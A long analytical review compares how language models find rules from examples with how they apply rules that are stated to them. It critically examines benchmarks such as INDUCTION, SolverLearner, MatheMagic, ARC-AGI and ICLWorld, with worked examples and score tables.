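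A model might answer instead that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. Sun and Saparov call this weakly correct, because it explains every observation. Strong correctness requires exactly the hidden statements. They also calculate a quality score:

quality = average uses per hypothesis in the model's explanation ÷ average uses per hypothesis in the intended one

The score is zero if any observation remains unexplained. In this example, each of the model's three hypotheses explains one observation and the intended hypothesis explains three, so the quality is 1/3.

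A model can get a perfect weak accuracy score by repeating the observations as hypotheses, since each observation explains itself. Its quality score would be only about a third, because each hidden statement typically explains about three observations. Sun and Saparov found that models repeated some observations in this way. Models also reversed statements ("all mammals are cats"), invented creatures, and gave a narrower rule alongside a general one that already covered it.

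But the simplest explanation isn't the most cautious. "Dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, even though the problem includes no observations of gergits. To check their preference against human judgement, Sun and Saparov had three annotators choose among three hypotheses for each of 100 questions. The quality score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, while always choosing the shortest hypothesis matched it 51% of the time. However, the instructions told the annotators to prefer concise hypotheses, so some of that agreement came from the instructions.

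A problem's size depends on the number of levels in the family tree of creatures. With one hidden statement and one level, all the models exceeded 80% on both kinds of accuracy. At four levels, Gemma 3 27B still explained the observations in nearly half the problems about which group an individual belongs to, but in about 10% of those about how two groups are related.

Problems with several hidden statements were much harder. When the tree grew from one level to two, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. The average number of hidden statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, so the deeper tree must have caused most of the drop. A model that scored 80% on three statements, and found each further statement at the same rate, would still score about 77%. At four levels, with an average of 47 given statements and 20 observations, the models explained all the observations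 at least 20% of the time but seldom found the intended set of hidden statements.

Those models are now old, and a later version of the paper adds o3 and GPT-5.4, which did better than Llama 3 70B throughout. They could usually explain the observations, but not always with the fewest assumptions. Their weak accuracy was often close to 100% on shallow trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

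### Formulas that fit only the examples

In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) used a formal language in which a program can check whether a rule fits and how long it is. Each problem shows several small "worlds", typically with between 5 and 12 objects. The model sees which objects have the properties P and Q, which pairs stand in the relations R and S, and which objects carry a label. It has to write a single formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. One kind of target formula is

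∀y (R(x, y) → ∃z S(y, z))

which picks out an object x if everything that x bears R to bears S to something.

Any formula that fits the given worlds counts as a solution, even if it differs from the original formula. Batzoglou then tested each solution in five new worlds labelled with the original formula. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each solved about 44% of the 375 problems. GPT-5.4's solutions were right in 92.6% of the new worlds when they were about as short as the original or shorter, but in only 24.8% when they were longer. The longer solutions often dealt with the given worlds case by case.

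Hard problems might have produced both long formulas and failures, so Batzoglou compared different models' solutions to the same problem. Compact solutions were right in 86.9% of new worlds, compared with 12.5% for bloated ones. This is strong evidence that short formulas generalise better on this benchmark, but not that the world in general favours short rules, because Batzoglou chose short formulas to label the objects.

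Another version of the task requires a formula that matches about eight worlds exactly and fails to match about two others. GPT-5.4 solved 79% of these problems, far more than in the earlier version, but even its short solutions matched only 12.1% of new worlds, because many formulas other than the original could meet these conditions. Someone who saw only the two success rates would conclude that the model was better at the second task.

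Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, tested newer models in August on 64 of the hardest problems, with up to six attempts each. In one condition, the models received the same prompt every time. In the other, a program repaired and shortened the best formula so far and showed the model which objects the formula still got wrong. "Holds up" in the table means the final formula was also right in every new world.

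| Model | First attempt: fits | Same prompt: fits | Same prompt: holds up | With repair: fits | With repair: holds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8% | 78.1% | 29.7% | 89.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.5% | 56.2% | 28.1% | 81.2% | 32.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.6% | – | – | 75.0% | 26.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 51.6% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
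| Kimi K2.7 Code | 7.8% | 18.8% | 15.6% | 34.4% | 18.8% |

With the same prompt each time, GPT-5.6 Sol fitted the examples in about four times as many problems as Kimi K2.7 Code, but it found less than twice as many formulas that held up. It was better than Kimi at finding the rule, but its lead was larger in fitting the examples without finding the rule. Its solutions contained 226 symbols on average, compared with 25 for Kimi's. Repair helped every model fit the examples in more problems, though for Grok 4.5 the share that held up fell from 25.0% to 18.8%, a difference of four problems.

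Batzoglou also ran a logic solver, with no language model, that searches mainly for a few shapes of formula suited to the benchmark. It found formulas that fitted only 28.1% of the 64 problems, but nearly all of them held up, giving good solutions to 25.0% of the full set. Restricting the allowed rules helped the solver in the way a preference for simplicity is supposed to help a model, though the solver had an advantage because its designer knew which shapes to allow.

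### When reasoning makes induction worse

GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved none of the 375 problems in *INDUCTION*. A year earlier, it had done better than reasoning models on a different test. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared four reasoning models, including o3, with four non-reasoning models. They found that the reasoning models were consistently worse at discovering unusual rules.

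The models read transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games played under hidden rules, some normal and some special, and had to state the rules. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on the same work, lists the rules. A normal chess piece might move any number of squares diagonally, while a special one moves in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. Under one special blackjack rule, a hand wins whenever its total is a prime number, even if it exceeds 21. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one.

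Most models got over 90% of the normal rules right. On the special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, and the reasoning models scored below 25%.

The two groups differed in size as well as reasoning, since the versions of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ in the test have 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. The chess transcripts also may show as few as three moves per piece, which may not be enough to identify the rule. A piece that moves one square diagonally three times fits both "one square in any direction" and "any number of squares diagonally", and both are among the normal rules. A model could therefore state a rule that fits every move in the transcript and still be marked wrong.

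Jin and colleagues explain the result by the way errors build up. They treat reasoning as a series of adjustments to a belief. If e is the gap between the belief and the truth, each step changes it as follows:

new e = (1 − γα) × old e − γε

Here α measures how well the step is aimed at the real problem, γ is how far the belief moves, and ε is random error in carrying out the step. A well-aimed step shrinks the existing gap but adds some noise, while a misdirected one (with α below zero) widens it. They conclude that expected error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is an ideal length.

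The equation produces an error that falls and then rises only if later steps are worse than earlier ones. If every step is equally good on average and the errors are independent, the same formula gives the expected squared error after each step. For instance, each step might divide it by four and add 3, which takes it from 100 to 28, then 10, then 5.5, and on towards 4, without rising again. Later steps can easily be worse when a model builds on a rule it has made up, but then the error rises because the steps get worse, not because there are more of them.

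Jin and colleagues' error counts fit this reading. Stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8% of failures in every game. Roughly 80% or more came from mistakes within a step, most often doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. That mistake made up 47% of DeepSeek-R1's failures in chess and 60% in dice. Other failures came from generalising too early or inventing a rule with no support in the transcript.

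Their remedy combines a template, worked examples, and a limit of 1,000 tokens to keep the reasoning short. The template makes the model identify the pieces or cards, propose rules, and check the rules against cases, while the worked examples steer it away from arithmetic. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20–40%, and in most games the reasoning models then overtook the others. However, the worked examples give the models a hint, because they include a warning against the most common mistake in this test.

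Later results mostly suggest the opposite. Reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o on Batzoglou's formulas, and o3 and GPT-5.4 led on InAbHyD. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in age and size, but the results make it hard to argue that reasoning harms induction in general. The 2025 finding is better read as applying to unguided reasoning by models of that time, on games where a few moves were consistent with several rules.

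### ARC-AGI at the end of 2026

The best-known test of finding rules from examples is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. In its first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to make the same change to a new grid, but doesn't have to state the rule. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these versions as tests of passive intelligence, in contrast to ARC-AGI-3, which puts the model into unfamiliar games without stating the rules or the goal. The model therefore has to create its own examples by acting and watching what happens.

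Systems can now solve most of the second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private test set in the results released on December 4. The best entry, Fields Model, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The teams built these systems for the competition, so the scores show that machines can find such rules from a few examples, but they are weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

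Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter from its provider.

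OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed the record as it grew. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings enabled.

Constantin's title is too strong if the September harness worked the same way, because letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no new information about the rules. It only saves the model from working them out again from its notes. A player who finds a rule by experiment has to remember what earlier moves did, so the standard harness measures note-taking as well as induction.

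## Tests that give the same rule as a statement or as examples

A model that scores 90% on syllogisms and 60% on grid puzzles isn't necessarily better at deduction than at induction, because the puzzles may be harder. A more direct comparison keeps the rule and the questions fixed and changes only whether the prompt states the rule or gives examples of it.

Addition in base 8, where a carry is worth 8 instead of 10, can be tested both ways. The stated-rule prompt gives the base and asks for 36 + 33. Six plus three is nine, which is one eight and one left over, so the last digit is 1 and 1 is carried. Three plus three plus the carried 1 is seven, so the answer is 71. The examples-only prompt asks for the same sum but replaces the base with an example, 76 + 76 = 174. Six plus six is twelve, but the last digit is 4, so the carry must be worth 8. The other column confirms this, because seven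 plus seven plus the carried 1 is fifteen, which is one eight and seven left over. A model that ignores the rule or the example and adds in base 10 will answer 69.

In the examples-only condition, the model has to find the rule and then do everything the stated-rule condition requires. If the statement is complete and the model understands it, the examples-only score shouldn't be higher than the stated-rule score. A higher score means that the model got something from the examples that it didn't get from the statement. A lower score shows how much having to find the rule lowers performance, but only if the model itself has to apply the rule in both conditions. Published comparisons disagree about which kind of reasoning is harder, mostly because some don't meet these requirements.

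### SolverLearner: an interpreter applies the rule

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, used the base-8 problem and others like it to test GPT-3.5 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4, both now historical. They took most of the tasks from earlier work by Wu and colleagues on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with a changed rule. They argued that a model that answers wrongly after seeing examples may still have found the rule but misapplied it. Their method, SolverLearner, has the model write a Python function that fits the examples, and an interpreter then runs the function on the test questions.

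The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition. The examples-only and SolverLearner prompts had eight worked sums.

| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base stated | 60.0% | 69.7% | 99.9% | 55.1% | 81.9% |
| Base stated, plus eight examples | 57.6% | 71.7% | 86.0% | 54.0% | 86.2% |
| Examples only, model answers | 25.5% | 26.8% | 54.5% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
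| Examples only, SolverLearner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4's functions were right every time, but when it was given the base and had to compute the sum itself, it scored only 55% to 82% in the unfamiliar bases. Cheng and colleagues concluded that deduction is the harder part for language models, in the sense that it accounts for the shortfall from a perfect score.

The paper has good evidence that these models found it hard to apply an unfamiliar rule. Given the same correct code, Python got every sum right, while GPT-3.5 got 39.8% right in base 8 and 19.6% in base 9. Qiu and colleagues had already found that models poorly apply even the rules they come up with themselves.

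The third row of the table doesn't fit their explanation, though. If GPT-4 always found the base and then computed correctly 60% of the time, it should have scored about 60% from examples in base 8, but it scored 25.5%. In base 10 it should have scored nearly 100%, since it made almost no mistakes in ordinary addition, but it scored 54.5%. The form of the prompt accounts for some of the base-10 shortfall, because adding examples lowered the score to 86.0% even with the base stated. The score fell from there to 54.5% only when GPT-4 had to work out that the base was ten. So GPT-4 found the base reliably when writing a function but much less reliably when answering a sum.

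The headline comparison also changes two things at once. For base 8:

| | Model computes the answer | Interpreter runs the model's function |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated | 60.0% | not tested |
| Examples only | 25.5% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues compare stating the rule without an interpreter to giving examples with one, and this is the only comparison in which examples come out ahead. When the model computes the answer itself in both conditions, stating the rule helps a great deal. They didn't test stating the rule with an interpreter, but the model would almost certainly have scored close to 100%, as it did with examples and an interpreter, because writing a function for a known base is easier than having to work out the base first.

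The stated-rule condition had another disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues left chain of thought out of the comparison because they regarded it as a way of improving deduction, but the SolverLearner prompt included a comment about writing the program "step by step".

The prompt also made the rule easier to find by saying that the base was unknown and asking the model to determine it, so the model only had to choose among number bases. Without that hint, the model could also have inferred "add normally, then add 22" from 76 + 76 = 174, which would make 36 + 33 equal 91. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that without such a restriction the search would become "overwhelmingly complex".

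The paper's results for Claude 3 Sonnet, another historical model, contradict the general conclusion. It scored 71.0% in base 8 and 18.5% in base 9 when told the base, but 0% in both with SolverLearner. In base 11 it scored 33.4% when told the base and 9.5% with SolverLearner. The low SolverLearner scores may reflect programming errors rather than a failure to find the base, because SolverLearner has the model write a function instead of doing the arithmetic itself. For example, Python's built-in conversion to base 8 puts "0o" in front of the digits, so a function that left those characters in would get every answer wrong.

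One function can answer every question in a base, so a score of 0% or 100% may also be based on very few attempts at finding the rule. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both scored exactly 9.5% in base 11, as they would if they had written equivalent wrong functions. Testing one function on a thousand sums measures that function's accuracy well but gives little evidence of how often the model would write a correct one.

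### When the statement leaves something out

Another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks puts the model in the middle of a 500-by-500-unit room. The prompt lists a direction for each of three objects and asks for their coordinates. With ordinary compass directions, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 11.9% of rooms. It scored 100% when eight examples were added, and also when it was given the same examples with no stated directions.

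GPT-4 surely knew where east was, but the stated-rule prompt omits two conventions that the examples show. The origin is in a corner of the room, and an object to the east belongs against the wall, at (500, 250). A model placed in the middle of the room could reasonably put the origin there. Identifiability matters for statements as well as examples, and these premises didn't determine the expected answer, so the 11.9% is very weak evidence about deduction.

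A task on word order has the opposite defect. Cheng and colleagues described an English-like language in which the object comes first, and asked for the subject, verb and object of "shirts sue hates". Each word can fill only one role, so a reader can work out that Sue hates shirts without knowing the word order. GPT-4 scored 100% both with the rule stated and from eight examples, which is weak evidence that it used either. The examples did help GPT-3.5, which scored 22.6% with the rule and 98.8% from examples alone on sentences that began with the verb and ended with the subject.

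Stating the rule can even lower accuracy. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 58.3% of messages from eight examples, 6.0% when the prompt also described the cipher, and none from the description alone. The function it wrote was correct every time. The description may have led it to shift letters one at a time, which it did badly, but this is a guess.

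### An Incomplete Loop: functions, colours and Kalamang

Liu, Neubig and Andreas had the model apply the rule both when it was stated and when it was shown only through examples, and stating the rule helped greatly in their number tasks. They drew 40 functions of the form ax + b, with whole numbers between −20 and 20 for a and b, and asked five questions about each. In one question, the inputs −10, 9 and 4 give the outputs −213, 167 and 67, and the model must find the output for 15. Raising the input from 4 to 9 raises the output by 100, so a is 20. Since 20 × 4 is 80 and the output for 4 is 67, b is −13. The answer is 20 × 15 − 13 = 287. A model given the function needs only this last calculation.

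GPT-4-turbo's rise from about 30% to 96% on this task is much larger than one would expect if it couldn't find the functions. When asked to write the function down, it usually got close. Across the test items, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.91 for its slopes and 0.85 for its constants. Asking models to propose a function before answering also raised accuracy well above the direct examples-only score. As in the base-8 test, whether a model found the rule depended heavily on whether it had to write it. In *MIRAGE* (2024), however, models given the same facts were noticeably worse at stating the rule than at answering new cases.

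The second task used an invented language of colour words. "Lug" means blue, "dax" means green, "bluf" makes the colour before it appear twice, and "walm" makes it appear three times. So "lug walm dax bluf" means "blue blue blue green green". Stating the true grammar helped every model except Llama-2-7b. But GPT-4-turbo did even better with the rules it had worked out from examples, although some of them were wrong, so a true statement is not always the most useful one for a model. GPT-4-turbo's own wording, or the examples it had retrieved for each word, may have suited it better.

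The last task was translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The models struggled in both conditions. A word list and a sketch of the grammar didn't help most of them much, and the two GPT models identified at most 5 of 18 grammatical features from sentence pairs. Most models' vocabulary guesses were right only 10% to 20% of the time.

A later study, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), tested which parts of a grammar book models use. For Kalamang, Nepali and Guarani, the benefit to translation came from the book's translated sentences. The grammatical explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contained. This isn't clear evidence that examples work better than rules, because the sentences tell a translator what the words mean and a grammar doesn't.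 The models did use grammatical information on tasks that depend on grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. All three of these experiments are now historical, and in the translation tests neither the stated rules nor the examples contained everything needed to translate.

### MatheMagic: nine altered kinds of arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) is a test that gives the model either a hint stating the rule or up to 512 examples. The sums come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that models may have memorised. A program changes the arithmetic in one of nine ways. The table shows what each change does to 123 + 10, which is normally 133.

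| Rule | What happens to 123 + 10 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap symbols | "+" now means "×" | 1,230 |
| Swap digits 1 and 2 | 213 + 20 = 233, then swap back | 133 |
| Reverse digits | 321 + 1 = 322, then reverse | 223 |
| Rotate digits | 312 + 1 = 313, then rotate | 331 |
| Add a constant | 133 + 5 | 138 |
| Negate | −(133) | −133 |
| Take the remainder | 133 divided by 11 | 1 |
| Substitute a cosine | cos 60° + 10 | 10.5 |
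| Change base | 133 written in base 8 | 205 |

The digit swap leaves this answer unchanged, as it does for 400 of the 2,025 questions, so a model that doesn't apply the rule still scores about 20%. O'Brien and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in every condition and ran GPT-5 in its thinking mode.

| Model | No rule or examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | Rule stated, no examples |
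|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.3% | 71.4% |

These models are no longer current, but they show that whether a stated rule or examples work better can differ between models. GPT-4o-mini did better with one sentence stating the rule than with 512 examples. GPT-5 did slightly better with 512 examples than with the sentence, about equally well with 64, and worse with 8. Leaving out the questions with unchanged answers makes the examples look less effective. Qwen2.5-72B's score with 512 examples then falls to 44.1%, while its score with the stated rule stays at 81.7%.

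GPT-5's small advantage from examples probably doesn't mean that induction was easier for it, since it still had to apply whatever rule it inferred. Some of the hints are ambiguous, and examples remove the ambiguity. In one hint, the numeral system has changed to base 8. The answer key converts only the result, so 15 + 4 becomes 23. Someone who took the numbers in the question to be in base 8 too, as in Cheng and colleagues' test, would answer 21. The prompt also includes the instruction to "answer using decimal numbers only", which could lead the model to answer 19 or 17. If each rule has an equal share of the questions, misreading about a third of the base-change questions would account for the whole 4-point difference.

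(The definition of the digit swap is easy to misapply as well. In a sample prompt where 1 and 7 change places, the paper gives 10 × 3 = 210. That swaps the digits in the question but not in the result, and the full rule gives 270.)

### Wrong answers that fit the examples

An example such as 15 + 4 = 23 fits both "write the result in base 8" and "add 4 to the result". For 20 + 10, the first rule gives 36 and the second gives 34.

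O'Brien and colleagues checked how often models lost marks for following a different rule that also fitted the examples. For each answer that differed from the answer key, they had Gemini 3.5 Flash turn the model's explanation into a Python function, without showing it the question or the examples. They counted the answer as correct if the function reproduced every example and gave the model's own answer to the question. With one example, this raised GPT-5's score by 59 points, but with 16 or more it made almost no difference.

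The check is reasonable. In a manual audit of 100 translations, 96% faithfully implemented the model's reasoning, although the audit was lenient with explanations that stated no clear rule. The result means scores from one or two examples are nearly useless as a measure of induction unless the prompt limits the possible rules. The low scores at 512 examples are real failures, because hardly any wrong answers came with a rule that fitted all the examples.

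O'Brien and colleagues also used the functions to separate finding a rule from applying it. Among GPT-5's wrong answers at 512 examples, the function gave the model's own answer 99.2% of the time but never fitted all the examples. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 80.3% and 2.7%. The typical mistake was therefore to settle on a wrong rule and apply it correctly. (The paper describes the higher figure as the share of rules that reproduce the examples. That can't be right, because the check for alternative rules would then have accepted nearly all of GPT-5's wrong answers.)

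They conclude that induction is harder than deduction. The split only partly supports this, because it covers only mistakes made in the examples-only condition and because Gemini worked from an explanation that already included the calculation, which makes agreement with the model's answer more likely. Qwen2.5-72B's scores by rule are better evidence. With 512 examples in both conditions, stating the rule raised its accuracy from 30.7% to 99.6% on the cosine substitution and from 24.9% to 85.3% on reversed digits. The model could clearly apply these rules but had failed to find them. Changing the base was the exception. The hint raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 43.6%, so the model's difficulty there was mostly in applying the rule or understanding the hint.

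### Ordinary arithmetic gets in the way

Many wrong answers were ordinary sums, which O'Brien and colleagues call reversion errors. They call an answer that is wrong under both the old and the new rule a novel error. With more examples, Qwen2.5-72B reverted less often but made more novel errors, because it applied the new rule incorrectly. On swapped and reversed digits, it still reverted often after 512 examples.

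One possible explanation is that models treat strange examples as noise. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues made prompts in which every example followed a different rule. With 64 such examples, Qwen2.5-14B gave the ordinary answer on 44.5% of the questions where that answer was wrong, compared with 14.5% when the examples all followed one rule. The model evidently detected a pattern in the consistent examples.

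The most informative control replaces the familiar symbols with letters, so that 5 + 4 becomes "5 A 4" and the model has to work out which operation A stands for. Logically, this is the same problem as working out that "+" now means "×". With eight examples, Qwen2.5-72B scored 96.4% with letters and 28.8% with swapped symbols. With 512 examples, it scored 99.6% and 44.5%. The model had little trouble inferring an operation from examples, but it had difficulty overriding a symbol's usual meaning. A prompt that states the new rule makes it explicit that the usual meaning no longer applies. So a large part of the accuracy lost when the rule is given as examples, at least for swapped symbols, comes from the difficulty of overriding that meaning.

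Giving the ordinary answer helped on rotated digits because it is correct for 65% of these questions. For example, rotating 52 by two places gives 52 again. Qwen2.5-72B's score hardly changed as the number of examples increased, and stating the rule lowered it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that telling a model about a new rule makes it more likely to change its answer from the ordinary one. If so, the model scored higher with examples alone because it had not found the rule.

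The researchers also tried to teach induction by training Qwen2.5-7B on eight of the rules and testing it on the ninth. The trained model usually did no better than the standard version. It did 25.5 points worse on swapped digits, and its only clear improvement was on negation, where it gained 31.3 points. These results come from one small model and one training method, so they are weak evidence that training can't teach induction, but they do show that practice on several rules doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

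### How many examples a statement is worth

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure how many examples a description is worth. If a model makes the same average error with a description and 2 examples as with 12 examples and no description, the description is worth 10 examples to that model. By the same logic, O'Brien and colleagues' hints were worth at most about 64 examples to GPT-5 and more than 512 to GPT-4o-mini.

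Nguyen and colleagues tested language models on a task where they could calculate the ideal answer. The model sees numbers scattered around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 60, and has to predict the next one. A description might add that the mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. The best prediction weights the two sources by their precision:

prediction = (c × m + n × ȳ) ÷ (c + n)

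Here m is the mean in the description, ȳ is the average of the n examples, and c is the number of examples that would be as precise as the description. If the description has a standard deviation of 30, c is (60 ÷ 30)² = 4, and two examples that average 540 give a prediction of 520. With a standard deviation of 10, c is 36, and the same examples give a prediction of about 512.

The more precise description was worth 34.6 examples to an ideal reasoner. With reasoning enabled, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B gained about that much from it. With reasoning off, every model gained less than a third as much from the same information. Testing a model on a stated rule while making it answer immediately can therefore badly understate how well it can use the rule, which is another reason to be cautious about Cheng and colleagues' results.

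The value of a statement also depends on whether the reader can trust it. For a linear function with five unknown coefficients, Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a very precise description was worth about 106 examples to a reader who had seen none, but fewer than 5 if there was a 10% chance that it described some other function. Examples also let the reader check the description. In the number task, when the prompt stated that 10% risk, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning enabled made this check about as well as the ideal reasoner. Studies that compare the two conditions normally assume that the model accepts the rule it is given, but a rule such as "+" means "×" gives it some reason not to.

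### The same rule as text or as video

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026), the newest comparison, tests models that operate computers and robots. Each model received a goal and an arbitrary rule about how to reach it, such as which items to select or how to format a message. The rule came either as text or as a video that showed a person following it but didn't explain it.

| Model | Computer tasks: text | Computer tasks: video | Robot tasks: text | Robot tasks: video |
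|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

The two strongest models that Liu, Li and colleagues tested did about equally well on the computer tasks whether the rule was given as text or as examples. The four weaker models did better with text, by 6.1 points on average. The models did need the rule, since when three of them attempted a subset of the tasks with only the goal, none completed more than 8.1%.

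Most of these tasks required the model to apply the rule to new items. On 13 easy ones, Liu, Li and colleagues also tested the models on the exact situation shown in the video. The weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time in that situation but only 46.2% of the time with new items. When the rule was given as text, their success rate was the same in both cases, which means that much of their apparent learning from video was copying. An examples-only test whose questions closely resemble its examples will overstate a model's inductive ability in the same way.

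Before acting, the models also answered a multiple-choice question about the rule. After watching a video, GPT-6 Astra chose the right rule 97.3% of the time on computer tasks and 98.0% on robot tasks, but completed only 57.7% and 19.6% of the matching runs. This gap resembles Cheng and colleagues' finding that application is the weak point. But recognising a rule in a list is easier than producing it, and applying the rule here includes finding buttons and moving a robot's arms. A run can therefore fail without a mistake in deduction, for example because the robot drops a block.

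### Why the verdicts differ

| Test and model | Possible rules | Who applies the rule | Examples | Rule stated | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4, base 8 | Number bases | Interpreter, for examples only | 8 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Same test, direct answers | Number bases | Model | 8 | 60.0% | 25.5% |
| Liu, Neubig and Andreas, GPT-4-turbo | Linear functions | Model | 5 | 96% | 30% |
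| O'Brien and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Nine kinds, not listed in the prompt | Model | 512 | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, GPT-5 | Nine kinds, not listed in the prompt | Model | 512 | 83.7% | 87.7% |
| *ICLWorld*, Claude Opus 5.5, computer tasks | Arbitrary | Model | One video | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The biggest difference comes from whether the model applies the rule itself or writes code that does. In Cheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 does better at deduction than induction when it has to compute the answers in both conditions, which is the reverse of their conclusion. Their result still matters to anyone who can run code, since a model that writes a correct function doesn't need to be good at base-8 addition, but it doesn't show that deduction is harder than induction.

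A rule is harder to find when there are more possible rules. Cheng and colleagues told the model to look for a base, whereas O'Brien and colleagues said only that mathematical notation had changed, and this larger search partly explains the smaller models' low scores. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) widened the search further, with 693 hidden functions taken from introductory programming problems and between 4 and 2,048 examples of each. Of the models tested, which are now outdated, o1-mini did best but stayed below 70%, and GPT-4o stayed below 40%. Yan and colleagues point out that this differs from Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that models are excellent at induction. This is a fair objection to the general claim, but the models also had to apply the functions themselves, so some errors may have come from applying a function rather than inferring it.

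More examples help by ruling out other rules and by giving a model more evidence for the intended one. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, examples beyond the first 16 ruled out few additional rules, yet GPT-5 kept improving. Stronger models benefit more from added examples. Between 8 and 512 examples, GPT-5 gained 14 points and GPT-4o-mini gained 7, even though GPT-5 started much higher. In Yan and colleagues' tests, most models stopped improving by 256 examples, well before the prompt was full.

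Across these tests, when the statement is clear and the model applies the rule itself, older and weaker models usually do better with the statement than with examples. This is to be expected, because a model given only examples has to work out the rule before applying it. The gap shrinks or vanishes for the strongest models. Where a model does much better with examples, as GPT-4 did with the room coordinates, one can usually find something the statement left out. None of these comparisons can show that deduction is generally harder than induction, or the reverse.

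Equal scores can also hide differences on individual tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 90 of the 110 computer tasks with text and 90 with video, and its scores at each level of difficulty imply that it completed between 70 and 88 tasks in both formats. It therefore completed between 4 and 40 tasks in one format but not the other, though some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

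## Tests of whether models follow the rules they propose

A model that gets a new case wrong after seeing examples may have found a different rule from the one the tester had in mind. Testers can allow for this by having the model write down its rule, using an interpreter to apply that rule to a new input, and comparing the result with the model's own answer.

Suppose the hidden rule replaces the first two numbers of a list with the sum of the second and third. One of the examples turns [3, 3, 7] into [10, 10, 7]. The new input is [3, 4, 7], so the right answer is [11, 11, 7]. A model might mistakenly write "the sum of the first and third", which also fits that example.

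| Rule the model writes | What the rule implies | Model's answer | Correct? | Follows its own rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second plus third | [11, 11, 7] | [11, 11, 7] | Yes | Yes |
| Second plus third | [11, 11, 7] | [12, 12, 7] | No | No |
| First plus third | [10, 10, 7] | [11, 11, 7] | Yes | No |
| First plus third | [10, 10, 7] | [10, 10, 7] | No | Yes |

A model can reach [11, 11, 7] without using the rule. It can start from the example, notice that the middle number has gone up by one, and add one to the first two outputs. This shortcut fails if the first number goes up instead, because the correct output for [4, 3, 7] is still [10, 10, 7].

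The tester can show the model the examples and ask for the answer directly, which tests whether the written rule describes what the model does. The tester can also give the model the written rule and ask it to apply that rule, which tests whether the model can carry it out.

### GPT-4 and its own rules

Qiu and colleagues did both in 2023, mainly with GPT-4, on four datasets. In ACRE, the model must work out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, it sees 14 phrases of an invented language translated into sequences of colours, and the rule is a grammar. In List Functions, the rules transform lists of numbers, and in MiniARC they transform five-by-five coloured grids.

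GPT-4 proposed up to five rules at a time, and a program ran each one on the examples. The program selected the rule that reproduced the most examples and showed GPT-4 the examples that rule got wrong. GPT-4 could then refine the rule, for up to three rounds. The refinements often just patched the earlier rule, as when GPT-4 first proposed removing the number 2 from a list, then changed this to removing 6 if the list contained it and 2 otherwise.

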